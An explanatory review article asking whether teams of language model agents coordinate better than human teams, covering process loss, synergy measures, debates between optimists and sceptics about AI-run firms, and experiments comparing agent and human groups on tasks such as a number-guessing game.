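# Do groups of language model agents coordinate better than human teams?

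## What it means for a team to coordinate well

A language model agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools like a file editor, search engine or command line. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, keeps shared files, carries messages and sets the rules the agent runs under. An agent team is two or more agents that exchange messages or share work on a task. Companies and laboratories now run teams of anywhere from a handful of agents to thousands.

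The case for building teams of agents starts from the limits of a single agent. A model can process only so much text at once, needs time for every step, and sometimes makes something up or overlooks a fact it needed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the history of computing. When single processors were no longer enough, engineers linked many machines together, then spent decades dealing with machines that used outdated information, overwrote each other's results or waited for the slowest one. Agent teams have the same problems, and human teams have similar ones.

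How well a team of agents coordinates depends on what it is compared with. There are at least four possible baselines: the team's own best member, a single agent with the same computing budget, several agents that never communicate with each other, and a team of people. A team can do better than one of these and worse than another.

### Four ways to be better

Comparing a team's score with what its best member would score alone shows whether working together helped. If the best member would have scored higher alone, working with the others made the result worse, even if the team did well.

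Teams also use a lot of computing, usually measured by the number of tokens the models read and write. A token is roughly a short word or a piece of a longer one. Four agents that each speak in four rounds of discussion take sixteen turns, and before each turn the speaker has to read what the others wrote. One agent with the same number of tokens could think for longer or check its answer several times. A budget-matched comparison gives both sides the same number of tokens, so that the team cannot win just by using more.

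Independent agents attempt a task in parallel without communicating, and afterwards a vote, a judge or a test picks or combines their answers. A team that beats one agent but only ties with independent agents probably owes its win to the extra attempts. Psychologists long ago developed the same control for human teams, called nominal groups, in which participants write down ideas in separate rooms and the experimenter merges the lists and removes duplicates. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) reports that real brainstorming groups hardly ever produced as many ideas as nominal groups, and that their ideas were no better on average. The main reason was that only one person can talk at a time.

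Most people have in mind a comparison with a human team, which mixes individual ability with coordination. If each agent alone outperforms every person on the human team, the agents can lose much of their ability to poor coordination and still win. That result would matter a great deal to someone deciding which team to hire, but we would learn very little from it about coordination. The claim that AI organisations have an organisational advantage is narrower. It means that they outperform human organisations because of how they coordinate, apart from how capable each member is.

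A team can look successful when compared with a vote among its members, even if it does no better than its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. The teams were drawn from a pool of Anthropic and OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A majority vote without discussion got 14% right, teams that discussed the questions got 28%, and the best single model got 29%. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful on 100 questions. Discussion therefore doubled the score of a plain vote, but the teams did no better than their strongest member would have done alone, at a fraction of the cost.

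### The shapes teams take

Results also depend on how the builders arrange the team. The simplest arrangement is to have the agents work independently, because the harness then only has to choose an answer at the end.

In a team with a lead and helpers, one agent plans the work, hands out pieces and assembles the results. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main agent writes code and sends helpers to search a large codebase. Each helper returns a short summary so that the lead's limited context doesn't fill up. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this structure as the starting point for most uses. Its weakness is that information has to pass between helpers through the lead. If a helper checking security finds a flaw in the login system that matters to another helper reviewing the architecture, the lead must recognize that it matters and pass it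 on. Details often get lost after several such handoffs.

A team that discusses as equals has no lead and no fixed roles. Pappu and colleagues used teams of this kind. Each model first gave its own opinion, the models then talked for four rounds in random order, and the majority view at the end became the team's answer.

A chain of specialists resembles a production line. MetaGPT, a system for writing software, assigns its agents the jobs of architect, coder and tester. The shortest chain has two agents, one that produces work and one that accepts it or sends it back with comments. How well this works depends on whether the checker has specific criteria. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to make sure the output is good will approve everything.

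Many working systems mix these shapes, and some add a shared store where agents leave findings for each other, or a queue from which long-lived workers pick up jobs. When a team has a central lead, one slow agent can hold up everybody. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect teams without a lead to have more messages, more idle rounds and more cases of two agents editing the same file. A finding about agents discussing as equals may therefore not hold for a lead with helpers, even when the models are identical.

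### Process loss

Psychologists who study human groups had to solve the same measurement problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. In 1972 Ivan Steiner proposed that one could work out, from a group's resources and the demands of its task, the most that the group could achieve. The group then achieves less, and the shortfall is process loss:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

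Steiner thought groups practically never reach their potential, a view that *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* describes as pessimistic. Later researchers added a term for process gains, which occur when people do better together than they would have apart.

A group's potential is the difficult part, because it depends on the kind of task. When a group pulls a rope, its potential is the sum of what the members can pull separately. When a roped party climbs a mountain, it is the pace of the slowest climber. When a group has to choose one solution to a problem, it is the best solution any member has. In the last case, each extra member helps less than the one before. If each member has a 50% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one does is 75% with two members and 87.5% with three. With twenty, it is so close to certainty that another member adds almost nothing.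 This arithmetic assumes that members fail independently of each other, which is doubtful for several copies of one model.

Speed has a similar ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, *s* workers can finish a job at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast as one worker, where *p* is the share of the job that can proceed in parallel. If half the job has to happen in sequence, five agents can be at most 1.67 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can be more than twice as fast. A five-agent team that reaches 1.67 has therefore lost no speed to poor coordination, even though the figure sounds low.

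Mieczkowski and colleagues compared agent teams with this ceiling in early 2026. Teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on sets of twenty small programming tasks. Each task was assigned to an agent in advance, so the agents did not have to negotiate over who did what. On the sets that were easiest to divide, where the ceiling for five agents is about 3.6, the teams overall fell significantly short of it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams accounted for most of the shortfall, and Sonnet 4.6 teams showed no significant shortfall.

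Some process losses come from poor timing, as when people fail to pull a rope at the same moment. Others happen when a member knows the right answer but the group chooses a different one. In a 1954 experiment that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, three-man US Air Force crews worked on a problem together after one member had already found the solution. Crews failed to adopt it about one time in ten when that member was the pilot, who had the highest status, and a third of the time when he was the gunner.

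### Weak synergy, strong synergy and the gap between them

*Decision Rules and Group Rationality* credits the psychologist James Larson with splitting group success into two grades. A team shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member. It shows strong synergy if it does better than its best member, or, in the slightly easier version that Pappu and colleagues use for agents, if it at least matches that member. To put a number on the difference they use the relative synergy gap:

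relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) ÷ best member's score

Suppose four agents score 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test when they work alone, and 72 as a team. The team has weak synergy because it beats their average of 65, but it doesn't have strong synergy because it scores below its best member. The gap is (80 − 72) ÷ 80, or 10%. A gap of zero means the team matched its best member, and a negative gap means the team did better. When the score counts errors, so that lower is better, the numerator is the team's errors minus the best member's. This gap exceeds 100% when the team makes more than twice as many errors as its best member.

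Depending on the study, a team's "best member" can mean the agent with the highest score over the whole test or whichever agent was right on each separate question. The second standard is much stricter, because one agent may know the chemistry and another the law. Pappu and colleagues use it when they report a 41.1% gap on Humanity's Last Exam. At least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of the questions, while the team got 28%, which is 41.1% lower in relative terms. The best single model got 29%, so by the first standard the relative gap is about 3%.

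Both numbers are correct. The larger one shows how much knowledge the team had but didn't use, though it probably overstates this a little because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If four members guess blindly on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time, but even a team that works well together couldn't know which guess to trust.

### Demonstrability

A group is much more likely to adopt its best member's answer when the others can see that it is right. Psychologists call this demonstrability. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013) summarises four conditions for it that Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986. The group must agree on a system for reaching the answer, such as the rules of algebra. It must have enough information to reach the answer. At least one member must know the answer and be able and willing to show it to the others. The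 others must be able to recognise that it is right. Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a scale, with algebra problems near the top and jury verdicts near the bottom.

*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) describes a 14-person team that investigated the cause of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. At a meeting, the physicist Richard Feynman took a piece of the rubbery material that sealed the booster rockets, squeezed it in a clamp and dropped it into ice water. It stayed squashed, so everyone could see for themselves that it could not have sealed anything in the cold.

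The easier it is to show that an answer is correct, the fewer members generally need to have it at the start. On an algebra problem, one correct member is usually enough ("truth wins"). On vocabulary or general knowledge, the correct member usually needs support from another member ("truth-supported wins"). On matters of judgement, the larger faction tends to prevail whoever is right. Hidden profile tasks, in which the right choice depends on facts that are each known to only one member, are hard partly because nobody else can confirm those facts.

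Groups of language models show the ally pattern too, at least on some tasks. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) studied groups on three sets of reasoning problems, one of them built from the logic section of the American law school entrance test. When only one agent began with the right answer, it usually failed to persuade the group, which ended up correct 21.6% of the time. When two agents began with the right answer, the group ended up correct 78.4% of the time.

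Demonstrability also helps explain why results from different fields conflict. A team member can show the others that a program works by running its tests, but usually can't show in the same way that a business strategy or a diagnosis is right.

### Human teams as a yardstick

Human teams are a less consistent benchmark than they seem. *The Task Space*, an experiment whose publication MIT Sloan (2026) announced in July, had 1,231 people do 20 tasks alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone. The choice of task could therefore do much to make agents look good or bad against human groups.

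Even on a single kind of task, ordinary groups can fail to match their best member. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 146 Romanian students to imagine a plane crash in the Canadian winter and rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival, first alone and then in groups of about three. The groups did about as well as their average member and clearly worse than their best one. Instructions can change this, as in the paper's second study, where 333 students did a similar exercise set on the moon. Groups that had learned by analogy to find their best member and improve on that person's answer beat their best member on average, while groups left to choose their own rule fell short.

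People can also do very well together. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) found that groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts to crack a code of letters and numbers than the best of an equal number of people working alone. The puzzle gives feedback on every guess, so it ranks high on demonstrability.

How well a group does compared with its best members also depends on the complexity of the task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, had people assign students to rooms under various constraints. On complex versions, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. The Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* adds that the quality of the groups'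 solutions declined as the problems got harder, but the gain in speed outweighed the decline. It also notes that laboratory studies mostly use very simple tasks, so they may exaggerate how much human groups lose by working together.

Most of these groups were strangers or classmates who worked together for about an hour. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, describe a surgeon who keeps two dedicated teams in adjoining operating rooms. Some of his nurses have worked with him for 18 years, and he says that few of his methods would be practical without that familiarity. Agents would find it much harder to outperform such a team than four students with a list of survival gear. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, argue that even the classic idea of demonstrability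 fits lasting teams poorly, because their members differ in expertise and their work has many parts. There is also little research on how well laboratory findings carry over to teams at work. *That Laboratory-Derived Findings Generalize to Work Teams* found that researchers repeatedly acknowledge this gap but have done little to fill it. Firms differ even more from the laboratory groups, because they have managers, contracts, records and years of habit.

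## Three views of AI organisations and where they disagree

Human firms spend a lot on managers, contracts and records, because employees have interests of their own, take years to train and know only part of what their colleagues know. Some writers expect organisations made of AIs to avoid most of these costs and so outperform human firms. Sceptics reply that extra agents add speed but do little for the hardest problems. Others think the result depends on the task, the harness and whether the models have been trained to work together.

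### The case for an organisational advantage

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the optimistic case in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and was only 25% sure that it roughly described how such firms would work. He imagines firms staffed and managed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a human can, not by the agents that existed when he wrote. His main claim is that people think too much about how clever each AI will be, and too little about what AIs can do together because they are digital.

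An AI firm that wanted another excellent engineer would copy one it already had instead of recruiting a new person. Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each with the skill and judgement of Jeff Dean, one of the company's most celebrated programmers. Training such an AI would be expensive, but the firm would spread the cost over thousands of copies, so it could afford to make each one an expert in many fields. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together and put the copies on a thousand different projects.

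Patel expects copying to change management even more than ordinary work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, so the company relies on some 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all of those managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. The whole company would then follow one person's idea of what it should do.

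The copies would also report back to a central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar". A human chief executive sees filtered reports and dashboards, but mega-Sundar would absorb what every copy had learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. The copies might send it summaries, or the numerical representations that models compute internally. Engineers might also edit its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Patel calls this merging, and expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

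The central AI would then send out new specialised copies, which Patel calls distilled. A copy that ran a data centre would understand every component in depth. He expects the copies to differ more in skills than in general knowledge, because storing facts takes up very little of a model.

Once a firm can copy any worker, filling a job costs only as much as the computing it uses. The firm could then spend the most on computing for its most important decisions. Patel thinks it might be worth $100 billion a year for Google to run "mega-Sundar", an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which could simulate several years of market developments before deciding whether to buy a competitor.

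Patel also suggests that successful AI organisations could reproduce, an idea he takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Branwen asked why excellent companies don't spread copies of themselves through every industry, and answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A company made of software could copy its staff together with their habits, and competition would favour the versions that worked best.

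### What coordination costs people

One of the largest costs comes from what economists call the principal–agent problem. Their "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may promise customers things the company can't deliver next year. The company can write a better contract or watch the manager more closely, but both cost money and neither works perfectly.

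People in a group have interests besides the group's, so some of them take the benefits and leave the work to others. Years before today's language models, Kaj Sotala and Nick Bostrom argued that digital minds could avoid this problem. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed perfect cooperation among the possible advantages, along with copying, better communication and the transfer of skills. A designer might be able to build digital minds without interests that compete with the group's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described "copy clans", groups of identical or nearly identical programs that share a goal and so avoid the conflicts found in large human groups.

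Patel agrees that the problem would disappear inside the firm, but he expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders. The AIs running the firm would know everything about it, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

Human employees are slow to train, and much of what they have learned is lost to the firm when they leave. Bostrom imagined copies of an AI that regularly synchronised their databases, so that each knew what the others had recently learned, which is far beyond what any human firm can do.

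Communication also gets harder as a group grows. If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, *n* people need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 links for five people and 499,500 for a thousand. A hierarchy needs far fewer, because each person only has to keep in touch with the centre. But somebody at the centre then has to understand everything that comes in, which no human can do for a large company.

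Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when it pays to put the centre in charge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two cafés in a chain. It compares what a manager gains from extra effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, when headquarters owns the cafés and when the managers own them. Central ownership is better whenever

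λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable the manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of the effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 20%, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6. It can also be better at lower values of λ, for example when headquarters' own effort is especially valuable.

This result assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If the managers can't pass that knowledge on, the model implies the opposite, that they should own the cafés. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and hard to put into words, which is why he thought central planning couldn't work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to turn a lot of that knowledge into data that a centre can store and copy. They conclude that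 firms will become larger and local managers will have less freedom.

Patel also expects larger firms. He relies on Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI makes internal coordination much cheaper, firms should grow. But Patel doesn't think one firm will necessarily absorb the whole economy, because a very large company can lose touch with what customers want, and it learns this through its profits and losses.

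### Five premises

According to Patel, the collective advantages of AIs come from being digital and have nothing to do with raw intelligence. If he is right, teams of today's agents should already show some of these advantages, since they are digital too, though he was writing about other systems. The argument rests on five premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

1. All the members share one goal. Copying alone doesn't guarantee this. If you copied a person who wanted to be rich, you would have two people who each wanted to be rich, and they might compete for the same money. A language model's goal also depends on its instructions. Two copies of Claude that bargain for a buyer and a seller want opposite things, although they are the same model.

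2. Communication is fast and complete. Agents read and write much faster than people do, but they mostly exchange text, and a summary always leaves something out. Reading also uses up computing. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents posts one message of 200 tokens and everyone reads everything. Each agent then reads about 200,000 tokens, and the team as a whole reads about 200 million. Complete communication may not even be desirable. Patel suggests in a note that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to compress information into a message turns it into actual insight.

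3. Skills copy perfectly. This is the safest premise, because two copies of a model's weights are identical. The trouble is that the copies have the same weaknesses too. A bank that hires fifty analysts gets people with different blind spots, and one analyst may catch what another missed. Fifty copies of one model are more likely to miss the same thing.

4. What one member learns reaches all the others. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns has to go into its context or into notes. The notes help only if another agent finds them, reads them and acts on them. Merging of the kind Patel describes, in which a central mind absorbs the experience of all its copies, is not something that today's teams of prompted agents do. A lead agent that reads its helpers' summaries is much more like a human manager reading reports.

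5. Headcount scales with computing. A company that can pay for the computing can start another thousand agents almost at once, with no hiring or training. This is already true. What matters is how much useful work the extra agents add, and that is where the sceptics concentrate their fire.

### The sceptical case

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding more agents helps much less than people expect. He criticises forecasts in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs. Many of these forecasts assume that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would make this process faster and faster.

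Naam first separates speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He accepts that more agents increase speed, because a thousand agents can work through a thousand separate problems at once. But it doesn't follow that they can solve a problem that was too hard for one of them.

Running more copies of an agent can greatly raise the chance of solving a problem, but only if each copy has some chance of solving it. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the problem needs an idea the model will never produce, the chance is zero however many copies try.

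He then turns to experiments showing that gains from adding agents on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He plots these results against the gains that the forecasts assume. The assumed gains are much larger at 100 agents and orders of magnitude larger at a billion. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless somebody finds a much better way to divide the work. The structure of machine learning problems may itself limit how far anyone can divide them.

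Going from a hundred agents to a billion is an extrapolation over seven orders of magnitude, so the second comparison is better evidence of how little support the forecasts have than of what a billion agents would do. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change.

His argument builds on an earlier essay about AI research. In one of its examples, OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This isn't a clean test of teamwork, because experiments need chips and time to run however many agents plan them, and some of the tokens may have gone into making the experiments better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find diminishing returns. In Smith's summary of their work (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026), AI progress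 has sped up, but each further step has taken more resources than the one before.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts Naam's concern into a growth model in *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The usual models include how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research effort. Epoch AI adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Self-improving AI then also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit. Better AI could raise it by improving the way agents divide their work.

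Some recent evidence goes against Naam. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared independent agents with teams of agents that had a shared directory and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires novel problem solving, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. The advantage grew with the size of the team. The teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could solve, which Naam doubts can be achieved by adding more agents. But the largest teams solved only about 8% of the tasks.

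In another test by Park and colleagues, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the best known human solution. But the researchers also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or when there is no clear way to measure progress. Compressing a program suits a team well because every agent can immediately see whether another agent's version is smaller.

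Large teams have also finished hard mathematical projects. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI used about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. These successes show that large teams can work, but they don't show how many of the agents were necessary.

Even if Naam is right about all of this, AI organisations could still beat human ones, because human research groups have diminishing returns too. If a tenfold increase in staff helps agents only a little, the comparison depends on how much the same increase would help a human laboratory. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the question matters while the underlying models are improving so steadily, with or without large teams.

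Patel has become more confident about AI since his essay on firms, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with organisation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AIs have advanced fastest, because results in both are easy to check. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The speed-up could come entirely from better individual agents, so it is weak evidence of how well they coordinate.

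### The view that it depends

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, think the optimists and the sceptics are both generalising too early. The researchers, from Northeastern and Stanford universities, argue that the same agents often succeed or fail at the same task solely because of how they are managed. Adding agents or changing a team's structure can help a lot, do nothing or make things much worse, and nobody can yet predict which. They propose a field called Agent Management Science to learn how to predict these effects, starting from what researchers know about managing people.

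This approach borrows several ideas about why organisations are difficult to run. Workers have limited information and limited capacity to reason. They need to share information, which takes time and effort. They also learn from one another, and sometimes draw the wrong lesson from a coincidence. These problems can arise whether or not the workers are human. Lattimer and colleagues used the management literature to redesign a team of agents for research-level mathematics, and its success rate on the hardest problems more than doubled. But a design that makes the team succeed at one task may be a poor choice for another, so general claims about "agent teams" are hard to defend.

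The researchers don't expect everything that holds for human teams to hold for agents. Agents lack human incentives and motives. A manager can also return an agent to an earlier state, replay what it did, or split it into several copies that each try a different approach, none of which is possible with a person. Other differences favour people. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also tend to agree with what they are told, work reliably only on shorter tasks than humans do, and often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next, even when they have a memory system.

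That last weakness is a problem for Patel's fourth premise. If an agent often can't use its own lessons on its next task, a thousand colleagues seem unlikely to benefit from them automatically.

How well agents coordinate also seems to depend on who the other agents are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. A lead agent with helpers may therefore coordinate well even when a group of equals built from the same model struggles.

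Poor teamwork may also be temporary, because most models learned to work alone and then received a prompt telling them to cooperate. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain make this argument in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). They begin with the reasons to use several agents. Parallel work saves time, and agents with separate contexts can use more tokens than one agent could handle in a single long context. Separate contexts also save memory, because one agent doing five unrelated subtasks in a row still has the first four in memory when it reaches the fifth.

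Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends out helpers to search for information, reportedly beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, using 3.75 times as many tokens. The result shows that a team can make good use of extra computing, but the team might not have won with the same number of tokens.

When Ho and Denain wrote, people planned much of the agents' teamwork in advance. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Research named the roles and specified how many agents the lead agent should start. Ho and Denain compare this with the early habit of telling models to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. They expect instructions for coordination to become unnecessary in the same way. Given enough computing power and trial and error, models could learn how to split a task, how to avoid undoing each other's work,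 and when to start other agents, so that they don't start fifty for a simple job.

Ho and Denain see some limits. Customers may not want to pay for so many tokens, and teams bring large gains only when a task splits into parts that don't need much shared context. They believe most economically important tasks can be split this way, but they call it an open question. They are also much less sure about agents from different companies with competing interests.

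Their forecast came true in part within six months. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose technical report appeared in February 2026. Moonshot trained a lead agent to create specialised helpers and run them in parallel, which cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5 compared with a single agent. Only the lead agent learned during this training, so Moonshot improved the team's manager without training the whole team to work together. The reported gain is also in speed, which Naam never disputed.

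Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design agent organisations with care, but he changed his mind in October 2026. He now says in *The Dot and the Swarm* that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". This puts him closer to Epoch AI than to Lattimer and colleagues, who want researchers to discover principles of management and build them into the harness. If models soon learn to organise themselves, a carefully designed harness could become obsolete as quickly as the old prompts did. For the same reason, experiments with prompted teams may underestimate what later models can do. But no one has tested the trained teams yet, so the claim that training will fix their problems is still a forecast.

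### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to questions that experiments and working systems can answer:

- On the same task, do agent teams lose less of their members' ability than human teams do? Patel's argument implies that they should.
- Do agents pass on the facts that only they have, and does the team use them? Fast communication is worth little if the important fact stays with one member.
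- How often do copies of one model make the same mistake, and do mixed teams do better? Perfect copying could turn out to be a weakness on tasks where members are supposed to check each other.
- With equal computing, when does a team beat a single agent or several independent ones? Naam expects the benefit to fade on harder problems, while Park and colleagues found that it can grow when agents have enough computing and clear feedback.
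- As teams get larger, do agents catch each other's errors and keep to their own jobs? If not, adding headcount could lower the quality of the work.
- Do agents still cooperate when their instructions give them different interests? Copies that share weights but not goals would be a test of how far Sotala's and Bostrom's argument applies to language models.
- Do these failures shrink with newer models, and does training for teamwork shrink them further? To find out, researchers would have to keep the task and the harness the same while changing the model, and then compare prompted teams with trained ones.

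## Agent groups and human groups on the same task

Only a handful of studies have given the same task to groups of agents and groups of people, and nearly all date from 2026. In most, the people did the task first, sometimes for another experiment more than a decade earlier, and the researchers then ran agents on the same problems. Researchers have also compared agents with human negotiators, and have run some human sessions on TeamBench, a test of teams with assigned roles. Agents had far more creative ideas than human teams in one study but often lost to people at a simple number game in another, so the results depend a good deal on what each task measures.

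### A number game without talking

In Group Binary Search, each player picks a number without seeing the others' picks, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone gets the same feedback about the sum and may change their number. The players can't talk to each other.

Suppose three players' numbers sum to 45 and the target is 60, so the group is 15 too low. If each player adds the missing 15, the sum jumps to 90. Now it is 30 too high, and if each player takes off 30, the sum falls to 0. The group would hit the target at once if each player added 5, or if one added 15 while the others stayed put, but the players have no way to agree on either plan. In general, if each of *n* players corrects a share *f* of the error, then

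next error = (1 − *nf*) × current error

The product *nf* is the group's total reaction. If it is 1, the group hits the target exactly. Below 1, the group approaches the target gradually. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but still gets closer each round, and above 2 it overshoots by more each round.

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared agents with 18 human groups from an experiment published in 2011. The groups had 2 to 17 players, and each played ten games of up to 15 rounds. In half the games, the players learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. In the other half, they also learned by how much. The agents were copies of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table shows the share of games that each kind of group solved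 when the agents reasoned step by step before answering.

| Players | 2–3, amount known | 2–3, direction only | 4–7, amount known | 4–7, direction only | 10–17, amount known | 10–17, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 86% | 64% | 48% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 95% | 72% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 89% | 12% | 56% | 0% | 10% |
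| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 95% | 4% | 76% | 5% | 15% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the agents generally did worse than people. That is clearly true of Gemini and Llama when they knew the size of the error, but the two DeepSeek models solved about as many games as people did, and DeepSeek-V3 solved more in the medium-sized groups. The data for the largest groups are limited to four human groups and 20 games of each type, so the difference between 50% and 45% is a single game.

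The table shows, oddly, that more information often hurt the agents. People solved more games when they knew how far off the sum was than when they knew only whether it was too high or too low, and small human groups needed an average of 4.3 rounds instead of 9.3. Llama's small groups solved only 48% of games when they knew the amount, compared with 95% when they knew just the direction. The worked example suggests that when players know the sum is 15 too low, each is tempted to add 15, which would make the group overshoot.

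The measured reactions fit this explanation. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error, which by the formula leaves 23% for the next round. Agent groups corrected about 139%, overshooting the target by 39% of the error. At that rate the error would still shrink fairly quickly, but some models overcorrected much more. Llama's medium-sized groups corrected 187% of the error, which leaves each miss 87% as large as the one before.

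People also learned to change their numbers less often as the sum approached the target. In the largest groups, 19% of players kept one number for a whole game, compared with 4% in the smallest. Each player who keeps the same number makes the problem easier for the others. No agent did this for a whole game, and most agents kept changing their numbers even near the end.

Human groups got faster with practice, by about 0.9 rounds per game when they knew the direction and 0.6 when they knew the amount. The agents barely improved, although every earlier round was in their context. Before the tenth game of one two-player session, a DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus agent worked out that about 38 would be a sensible opening number. It then listed its nine earlier openings, all of them 25, and chose 25 again. The target was always at least 51, so their first attempt would fail if its partner also opened with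 25.

Instructions to develop a steady role and to react less if the others seemed to be overreacting did little to help, and most groups whose agents got them needed more rounds than before. Groups that mixed Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek agents did especially badly, solving 14% of the small games and none of the larger ones when they knew the amount.

Training had a much bigger effect. Maini and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini rewarding an agent whenever it kept its previous number and gave a coherent reason for doing so. Before training, the model almost never kept its number, and by the end it almost always did. The best results often came from versions partway through training, which solved more games in fewer rounds, because a group can't correct mistakes if no agent changes its number. Developers can therefore train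 agents to change their numbers less often. It is less clear whether a model can learn when to keep its number, because the reward was for keeping it and not for winning.

### A contest of ideas

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked teams for one creative idea at a time. Two of the six tasks were about social problems (plastic waste and educational inequality) and two were about business (supply chains and staff turnover). The other two were deliberately strange, so that models couldn't have memorised an answer. One was about a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", and the other was about a discovery that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for your health.

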